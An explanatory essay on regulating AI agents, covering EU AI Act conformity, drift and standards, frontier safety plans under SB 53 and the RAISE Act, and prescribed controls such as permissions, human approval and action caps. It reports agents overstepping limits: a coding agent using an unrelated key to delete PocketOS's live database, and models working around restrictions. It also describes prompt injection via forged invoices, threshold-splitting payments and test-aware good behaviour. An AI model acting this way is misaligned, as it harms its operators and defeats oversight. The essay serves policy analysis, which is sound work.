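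The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessors, so the recruitment agent's provider assesses its own product, declares that it conforms and registers it in an EU database. This avoids the kind of queue that built up at England's Gateway 2, but no independent expert reads the evidence before the agent starts rejecting applicants. Shergold and Weir criticised the same arrangement in Australia, where engineers certified their own alternative solutions.

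Public checks come later, through national authorities that can demand documents and data, order a recall and, in some cases, inspect source code. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time staff for the national body, which would also have other duties. By comparison, England's building regulator had about 343 people working on applications in an average week.

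When the agent contacts applicants, Article 50 requires its provider to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI system. An inspector could easily check this by applying for a job. However, a private employer generally doesn't have to assess how the agent affects applicants' fundamental rights. That duty applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

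### Does Article 15 measure the right thing?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15 uses accuracy, robustness and consistency as proxies for whether a system does what people expect of it, rather than requiring this directly. These proxies work for fixed tasks, such as recognising images, where a tester can compare each output with a known answer. Many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer, and measuring consistency doesn't help if the accuracy measure it depends on means little.

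The main example is a vending machine business that the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude model to run. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. That success did not predict how the same system would then do at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

In recruitment, a provider could define accuracy as agreement with an employer's past hiring decisions. This proxy can mislead, because a tool that reproduces bias in those decisions could look accurate. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it had learned from historical data to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities.

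Much of a hiring agent's work has right answers. A tester can check whether the agent rejected anyone who met all the stated criteria, emailed the right person or offered an interview time that was free. The tester can also change only the name on a CV and see whether the ranking changes. Article 15 does not prevent a provider from using these measures.

The article is also broader than its critics suggest. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act treats robustness mainly as a matter of technical faults and backups, but they accept that the wording might cover failures among several interacting agents. It also seems to cover instructions to the agent that an applicant hides in a CV. Article 9 requires providers to keep reviewing risks, so a provider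 that learns of a new kind of failure can't ignore it just because no metric captures it.

The criticism is therefore more convincing as a prediction of how firms will behave than as a reading of the law. A provider may choose a flattering metric and decide for itself what level is "appropriate", and no outsider has to agree before the agent goes on sale. The European Commission has not yet issued guidance on this. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and it has promised further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Nannini and colleagues note that the Commission's help desk called its views on agents "only preliminary".

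Gardhouse and colleagues also call Article 14 naive, because its drafters assumed that people can follow what an agent is doing and halt or reverse it. A person can't take back a rejection email once the agent has sent it, but the provider can make the agent hold every rejection until a person approves it. Nannini and colleagues recommend approval before an irreversible action when reviewing it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk. To avoid a bottleneck, they suggest that the agent continue work that doesn't depend on the held action.

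Such a control satisfies the wording of Article 14 fairly well, but it protects applicants only if the person approving the rejections reads them. The Act doesn't clearly require an employer to set up complicated oversight just because the instructions recommend it, so a careful provider would build the approval step into the product.

### Can an agent that drifts comply?

A provider must reassess a system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition suits a new version of the recruitment agent, because the provider knows when it is replacing the model and can test the replacement first.

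Agents can also change without a new version. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Planned adaptation.** The agent chooses among documented tools or uses information from the current session. If the provider assessed this behaviour beforehand, it is not a modification.
- **Continued learning.** The provider retrains the model on data from its use. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.
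- **Emergent drift.** The agent builds up memories over many sessions, or combines its tools in ways that nobody expected.

A recruitment agent might remember which candidates a manager liked and, over several months, come to favour graduates of one university. No one would have modified it on any particular day. The EU's general test for software changes was written for separate updates, and Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the framework.

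They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If a provider can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when assessed, it can't show that the agent remains accurate, robust and open to oversight, or tell whether the agent is due for a new assessment.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to recruitment agents. Nannini and colleagues were wrong to write in April 2026 that the essential requirements were "already binding". The high-risk requirements were then due to apply from August 2026, and the Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 for these agents. Until then the Act does not keep such an agent off the market, though employers must still obey data protection and discrimination law.

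The argument is stronger as a prediction for December 2027, but it depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider can prevent a good deal of drift by fixing the model version, restricting the agent's tools and clearing its memory between sessions. Nannini and colleagues themselves describe a minimum for providers that allow more change: dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules; continuous comparison with its behaviour at the original assessment; and thresholds that trigger a new assessment.

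For the recruitment agent, the provider could run the same 1,000 test applications every week. If the agent shortlists about 30 per cent of them, chance alone would make two runs differ by no more than about four percentage points 19 times out of 20. The test would therefore reveal a ten-point shift but not a one-point shift. It would also miss any change that didn't affect those applications, such as ruder emails.

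The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and proportionate oversight, not that a provider detect everything, so an authority could accept some undetected drift where the likely harm was small. The conclusion seems right for an agent that keeps unrecorded memories and decides who gets an interview, but wrong for high-risk agents in general. The conclusion is most worrying for systems made of several interacting agents, because Nannini and colleagues found no validated methods for measuring drift in them.

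### The standards arrive late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Slides in a Council of the European Union document show that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the high-risk requirements were due to apply. Even if the standards bodies had met the new deadline, providers would have had almost no time to use the standards before the requirements applied.

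According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 that the most delayed drafts could skip the final vote if they had enough support at the public enquiry stage. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, so the first edition might contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

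EN 18286, on quality management, was the first major standard to be completed, in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory* (2026). It supports Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its own work. In early 2026, the drafts for Articles 9, 14 and 15 had not reached public enquiry, and the risk management draft alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. In July, Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards for high-risk systems by the end of the year.

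Publication does not create the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission will first review each standard's substance and then decide whether to cite it. Even when the Commission cites EN 18286, a provider that follows it will gain nothing under Article 15, because the standard doesn't say how accurate an agent must be. An international certificate is no substitute. Many firms point to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, but Nannini and colleagues explain that it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to other people. (Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code of practice for general-purpose models gives a presumption of conformity, but European Union lawmakers state in the Omnibus that such codes do not.)

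### Should the law wait for the recipe?

According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have applied the requirements six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. The proposal also set final dates in case the standards never came. The adopted law keeps only the final dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

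If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the recruitment agent's provider will have to devise its own way to meet the Act's requirements. It won't need to wait for approval, but it will have to declare that its agent complies without knowing whether an authority will later agree. A large company can more easily afford lawyers and testers to reduce that risk than a small one can. The Commission could help by issuing "common specifications", official technical rules that it may write if the standards process fails.

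New Zealand's leaky homes show the risk of making firms meet a general duty with no approved method. The AI Act's requirements for the recruitment agent would be riskier in one respect, because no council or certifier would review the provider's evidence before sale.

The delay also leaves job applicants without the protections that lawmakers had promised them for August 2026 for another 16 months. Most members of the committee that writes the standards come from industry, and firms that dislike the law have less reason to finish a standard if its absence postpones the law. Nobody has shown that this caused the delay. Fixed dates weaken the incentive to stall, but lawmakers have now moved the date once.

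The case for delaying the accuracy and robustness requirements is reasonable, because without a European standard every provider would have to invent and defend its own tests. The case is much weaker for controls, because a provider doesn't need a standard to add a stop button, keep logs or hold rejection emails for approval. Lawmakers could have applied the control requirements first, but they postponed all the high-risk requirements together.

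The Omnibus also confirmed a generous exemption for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment agent before the requirements apply, it can keep selling that agent without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Most providers will probably want to install a newer underlying model before long, which should count as a significant change. But the Omnibus does not settle whether an agent's design has changed if its memories alter how it treats applicants while its code stays the same.

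## Safety plans written by the developers

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for. California, New York and the EU have also made rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models, regardless of how the models are later used. These rules are mainly management-based. The developer has to write a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish at least part of it, and follow it.

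### Three versions of one duty

California's law, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53.

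In Europe, the AI Act puts duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that its own methods are adequate, much as a builder does when proposing an alternative solution.

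| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write a plan | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | The same, if the model is available in New York | Signatories whose models used at least 10^25 operations, or that the EU designates |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer | The developer | The developer, which also commits not to proceed if a model exceeds it |
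| What the public sees | The plan and a report on each new model, with redactions | The same | Summaries where needed; the full documents go to the European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
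| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

An SB 53 plan has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The use of outside assessors is also on the list, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the law leaves their use optional.

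The EU code is more specific. Signatories should have outside evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts. The code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release. Security must at a minimum protect the model against insiders and against outside attackers other than states. (The code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider.)

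The American laws cover only very large disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but a payment agent would have to steal more than $1 billion in one incident to qualify. Even then, the company using the agent would have no duties under SB 53 unless it had also trained the underlying model.

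Some serious incidents also fall outside the reporting duty. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Under the law, a developer must report a loss of control or theft of a model that injures or kills someone, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a model that deceives it in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

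### Who decides how much risk is too much

SB 53 defines how much harm counts as catastrophic but doesn't set a maximum probability for it. Earthquake engineers, by contrast, design buildings to stay below a maximum probability of collapse. Each AI developer chooses its own thresholds, so two developers could publish quite different limits and both comply.

A developer that breaks its own plan can be fined, but the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a plan. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's fines would originally have been ten times higher. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that ban.

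Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, but it makes outside evaluation compulsory. A draft bill released in Congress in June 2026 would override state laws on AI development, including these, for three years.

### The case against fixed rules

Fixed rules work best where products are stable and similar, and Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is neither. Models differ in design and training data, the same model can do thousands of different jobs, and harm can come from the hardware, the software, the data or the training. If a regulator banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from checking for this.

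Under a management-based rule, the developer would have to keep looking for such problems itself. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, though the suggestion benefits from hindsight.

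They also cite evidence that such rules can work. Toxic pollution fell in American states that required factories to write prevention plans, and illnesses from fruit juice fell after regulators required food safety plans. But officials could measure the pollution and count the illnesses, whereas SB 53 concerns disasters so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of whether the plans were good.

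Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. For instance, a regulation could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis helpline when someone asks how to harm themselves. They also warn that firms may "go through the motions" of planning unless somebody audits them.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", and write more specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. Some rules, such as those on what information developers must report about their models, could be specific from the start. American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific rules and later adding a more principle-based approach.

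The proposal depends on close oversight in the early years. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new model, and officials would need access to information and the power to correct bad practices. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some officials could work permanently in the developers' offices.

They accept that more detailed rules might be better if the assumptions behind this advice are wrong. They assume that nobody yet understands the risks well, that developers are best placed to invent safeguards but have reasons to spend too little on them, and that the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with vague rules.

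The assumption most open to doubt is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is probably true the first time, because a regulator can reject an obviously weak plan without knowing the best one. But regulators have to judge again for every plan and every new model. England's building regulator took months to judge each design, even though it had functional requirements to apply and a whole profession to recruit from.

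SB 53 follows the first half of this advice much more closely than the second. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Those means are weaker than this description suggests. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of models, but SB 53 gives it no power to reject a plan or inspect a developer. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its plan or misleads the public, but only after learning that it has done so. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

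New York can move from principles to rules more easily than California, because its financial regulator can issue regulations under the RAISE Act "as needed". In California, a state department can only recommend that legislators update certain definitions. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticises this limit and calls for federal agencies that could set minimum safety measures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The two papers could both be right if legislators revisit the subject soon enough.

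### What happened in meat plants

American meat plants have written their own safety plans since the late 1990s. Before that, federal inspectors relied mainly on looking at, touching and smelling carcasses, which can reveal disease or dirt but not bacteria. Under the newer system, a plant identifies the hazards at each stage of production and the steps where it can control them. It then sets a limit for each of those steps, such as a temperature, and records its measurements and what it does when it misses a limit.

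As a result, inspectors now spend more time reading records and judging whether the plant's own system works. An inspector who finds dirt on a carcass can have it removed, but one who finds it every week has to decide when the individual lapses add up to a failed plan. That decision is harder to make and more expensive for the plant.

In 2002 the food company ConAgra recalled 19 million pounds (about 8,600 tonnes) of beef because of possible contamination with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Problems had occurred repeatedly before the recall, but nobody had taken effective action. A plan and records are not much use if nobody has to respond after a set number of failures. A fixed rule, such as stopping production after the third failure of the same check, could have helped here.

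One recall doesn't show that the plans made meat more dangerous, and inspectors could not have smelled the *E. coli* under the old system either. But the comparison is worrying for AI because meat plants had government inspectors on site, and the government, rather than the plants, set limits on salmonella in raw meat. SB 53 provides neither, although some AI companies have recently agreed to let in outside assessors.

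Without inspectors, much depends on employees reporting problems. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act.

### When a developer changes its own limits

A developer can also avoid breaking its plan by changing it. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The new version does not have to be as strict as the old one.

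Anthropic provides an example, though with a voluntary policy rather than a plan required by law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would be unable to do safety research on the most capable models. The company also said that telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved difficult, and that governments had been slow to act. It said it would publish regular risk reports and separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

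A pause by one of several close rivals might delay dangerous AI very little, so the argument about competition is reasonable. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a company could use the same argument to abandon any promise that hurt its business. Outsiders therefore can't rely on a self-imposed limit when it matters most.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February change. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want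 AI to develop faster, so they may agree on little beyond the criticism.

In April 2026, after changing its policy, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS argues that this restraint depended entirely on the company's attitude, since no authority could have compelled it and another developer might have chosen differently. In June, however, the federal government used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from accessing Mythos. This was an emergency use of a trade power, and companies could not have planned for it as they could for a published safety standard.

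### Binding duties and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to impose limits on all the leading developers at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, he outlines legislation that would require:

- risk assessments and testing by outsiders
- evaluators working inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
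- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. His proposal fits Anthropic's reasons for the February change, because a duty on every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. It would do less about competition from developers in other countries. The waiting period is the most prescriptive part. An official could enforce it by checking dates, but only after somebody had defined "much stronger".

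In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their rivals. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic can afford assessors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and a compulsory wait could protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

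However, the duties would fall on frontier developers, and a government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic itself. Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. CSIS found that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their requirements for outside evaluation amid industry opposition, and that the bills that passed mostly matched what companies already did. So a company's support for a rule is poor evidence for or against it, and it matters more who sets the limits and who chooses the assessors.

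California is considering similar powers. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024. One of those parts was a "kill switch" for dangerous models, an idea that CSIS had described as losing support a few months earlier. Newsom also signed laws creating a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

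The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would examine models during training, development and use. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Three academics and a former White House technology official advised on the report, so such duties are harder to dismiss as Anthropic's idea alone. The recommendations are not yet law, and officials would still have to write the standards and decide how much risk a developer may take.

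## Lists of required controls for agents

Under California's law, each developer chooses its own safeguards. Regulators could instead give every company that uses an AI agent a list of controls to install, much as a prescriptive building code lists permitted materials. Several governments have published guidance of this kind, though most of it is voluntary.

### The case for prescription

In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found a key to the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the key to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

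An outcome target such as "do not destroy customers' data" would have made PocketOS answerable for the loss without requiring it to move the key. A prescriptive rule could have required that an agent working on test systems have no access to keys for live ones. An inspector could check this by searching the files the agent can open. The rule would work for any model, because no agent can use a key it can't reach.

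The best argument for prescription is that, although the model inside an agent changes often and is hard to predict, the systems around it are mostly ordinary software, such as login checks, databases and bank limits. Coglianese and Lazer thought prescriptive rules viable for operations that are similar and stable, and these systems come much closer to that description than a language model does.

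Controls can also be in place before there is any evidence about results. The payment agent would need about 300,000 payments without a failure to show that it met its target, but an inspector could test its spending limit on the first day. A small company like PocketOS is also unlikely to employ anyone who could devise a safety method and prove that it works. With a list, the company would know what to do and a breach would be obvious, as with England's ban on combustible materials in the walls of tall blocks of flats.

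### What governments have listed

Singapore has the most detailed guidance, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced in January. IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

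IMDA separates what an agent can do from how much it decides for itself. A software agent that can read any file but change none has little power, even if it chooses every step. IMDA asks companies to choose controls based on both factors, as well as on how sensitive the data is and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. So the framework is partly management-based, and a regulator would have to turn its recommendations into requirements before an inspector could enforce them.

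The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in August 2025 to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue, but most private companies don't have to. In February 2026 NIST also started an initiative on agent standards. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including Britain and the United States, advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and to deny them unrestricted access to sensitive data, according to dig.watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

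Five controls come up repeatedly in guidance and proposals for agents: narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent, records of its activity, human approval of consequential actions, and a way to stop the agent.

### Permissions

Narrow permissions limit the damage from an agent that makes a mistake or follows a fraudster's hidden instructions. The payment agent might be allowed to read invoices and pay existing suppliers but not edit the supplier database. IMDA applies the same idea to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps. IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent.

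It also advises them to attempt forbidden actions before deploying the agent. An inspector could do the same by telling the payment agent to change a supplier's account number and checking whether the database blocks the change. This test gives much better evidence than a document listing the agent's permissions, because some restrictions exist only as written instructions to the model. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" these instructions, and prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software.

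Even an enforced permission can be too broad to help. Some agents use a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing. Such an agent could have a single approved tool, "computer", and still do almost anything an employee can do online. Dividing work among several narrow agents doesn't always solve this, because one agent may read a forged invoice and pass its hidden instructions to another that can move money. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", or mapping every path that untrusted data can take through the system. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction.

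### Identity and records

If five agents share one login, nobody can tell which one sent a payment, and nobody can switch off only the faulty one. IMDA therefore recommends that an OpenClaw agent have its own identity and credentials. To check this, an inspector could pick ten payments and ask the company which agent made each one and which employee was responsible for it. A company could pass a check of its documents but fail this one if its agents had separate names but used an employee's password.

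Identifying agents is a bigger problem between companies. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites data from the security company Arkose Labs on agents visiting its customers' websites. Of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate, 97.7 per cent carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose classified the sessions itself and sells products to deal with the problem, so the figure is only a rough guide.

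Activity records help a company find errors and work out what caused them. An inspector could choose a payment and try to reconstruct each step from the invoice to the bank. The records would be useless if the agent could edit them, if they contained only the agent's own explanation of what it did, or if nobody read them. In Arkose's February survey of 300 business leaders, only 26 per cent were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

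Outsiders usually can't tell whether an agent has any of these controls. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, academic researchers documented 30 deployed agents, largely from public information, and found that most developers shared little about safety. A developer may have good controls that it hasn't described, but a customer choosing between two agents wouldn't know about them.

### Human approval

Approval is meant to catch harmful actions before they happen, especially those that nobody can reverse. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

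- A person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as making any payment, and the person can take over at any time.
- The agent asks only at critical steps, such as making a payment above a set amount.
- The agent asks for no approval, though somebody may audit its work later.

The main weakness of requiring human approval is **automation bias**, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. The clerk in the first section who approved three hundred requests a day without reading them would satisfy such a rule. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Three hundred requests in an eight-hour day leave 96 seconds for each, so a log showing that most approvals took four seconds would be strong evidence that the clerk wasn't reading them. A low rate of refusals is harder to interpret,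 because the agent may make few bad requests or the clerk may not be checking them.

An inspector could settle this by slipping forged invoices into the queue. A clerk who catches 30 forgeries in a row probably misses fewer than one in ten, by the 3/*p* rule from the section on self-driving vehicles. This tests the result of a prescribed control, and it costs far less than testing the whole agent. The test would work only if the clerk didn't know about it and the forgeries were as good as a real fraudster's.

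Companies can also require human approval only for the actions that need it most. One IMDA case study is Dayos, a business software company that replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo the error, and whether human review was practical.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
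|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them alone; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Corrections to accounting categories, failed connections | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate. It also treats password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the first new password to an impostor, nobody can take back any data the impostor copied. Only the person who made the request appears to confirm the agent's proposal beforehand, so an impostor would approve it. A law that required approval for "irreversible actions" would need to deal with cases like this, and companies would have a financial reason to classify as much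 as possible as reversible.

### Stopping the agent

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act include a stop button, which is for harm that is already under way. An inspector can press it while the agent is working and time how long the agent takes to stop. The inspector should also check that queued payments stop.

Even if the button works, it may be too slow because a person has to notice the problem first. If a faulty agent sends a £490 payment every second and somebody notices after five minutes, it has already sent 300 payments worth £147,000. IMDA acknowledges that agents' speed makes it hard to detect and prevent unauthorised actions in real time. An automatic limit would take effect without anyone having to notice the problem.

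### A limit on acting alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes an automatic limit of this kind for much larger dangers, including human extinction. The law would cap the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a human has to step in. Designers can remove obviously harmful actions from an agent's options, but Osogami argues that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of individually harmless actions is safe.

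Osogami objects to laws that judge a model's danger by the amount of computation used to train it, because agents gain much of their ability from computation they do later, while they reason about a task. That computation is hard to measure, because agents can work in parallel and reuse earlier results. Regulators also can't observe everything an agent might affect, but they can count its actions.

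The limit would rise gradually. An agent could take up to *T* actions in a row once there was enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carried very low risk. A company would submit three things to the authority:

1. a list of the actions the agent may take by itself
2. the proposed limit, and how the company counts actions
3. evidence that shorter sequences have been safe.

The idea would be useful even for the payment agent. If the agent split a large sum into payments of £490 to stay under the £500 approval threshold, a limit of ten payments between human reviews would stop it at £4,900.

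Deciding when the evidence is good enough is difficult. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into 512 billion different sequences of nine, so nobody could test them all before allowing a tenth action, and a regulator would have to accept a sample. By the 3/*p* rule, 30,000 runs without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. Raising the limit from ten actions to 100, one at a time, would take 90 such rounds, or 2.7 million runs. Larger steps would need fewer runs, but each would allow sequences further beyond those tested. Osogami also warns that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

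Companies could also game the count, since a single action, "run this program", could contain a thousand bank transfers. Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as requests to other software, but does not specify exactly which ones. When agents work together, their actions would count jointly, though Osogami has no solution for agents that combine by chance.

Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but admits that making the agent halt reliably is an open problem. It would be safer to put the counter in the software that carries out the agent's requests, where an inspector could test it and the agent could not change it. A tired employee might still press "continue" at each pause without reading anything.

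### Registering agents

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, addresses the different problem of finding someone to hold responsible. Someone who signs a contract with an AI agent may have no way to find out who sent it, whereas anyone suing a company can look up its registered address. Hadfield therefore wants the law to require agents to be registered. If lawmakers decide to make an agent's user or developer liable, she also wants the agent publicly linked to an accountable person or business. She thinks agents may eventually need to own assets and be sued in their own right, as companies are, which would also require a register.

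Businesses that deal with agents would do much of the enforcement, since they would have to check that each agent had a valid registration. If an agent broke the law, the authority could revoke its registration, and nobody could then lawfully trade with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". Unlike a stop button, it doesn't depend on the cooperation of the agent or its owner.

An inspector could check a registration in seconds, but it would show only who was responsible for the agent. A registered agent could still pay the wrong supplier. Hadfield expects governments to add rules on how agents must behave or what training they must have, and she sees the register as a way of enforcing them.

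The system would also depend on businesses knowing when they were dealing with an agent. An agent using an ordinary browser can look like any other customer, and a dishonest owner has reason to hide that it is an agent. If Arkose's figures are roughly right, a website that turned away every agent without a verified identity would now lose nearly all the legitimate ones. Registration would have to become common before businesses could practically check for it. Revoking a popular agent's registration would also be drastic, since every company that relied on the agent would have to stop using it at once.

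### Cost, evasion and obsolescence

Human approval is the most expensive control on the list. If a company makes 1,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks take 33 hours a day, more than four clerks' full-time work. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. Permissions and records cost money mostly to set up, so requiring them of everyone is easier to justify.

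A company might also avoid the listed controls by arguing that its product is not an agent. IMDA says there is no consensus on the definition, and many business systems follow fixed rules for some steps and leave others to the model. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing each control on what the software can do rather than on the type of product. A rule for "any software that can send money without a person's approval" would cover a payment agent whatever its seller called it.

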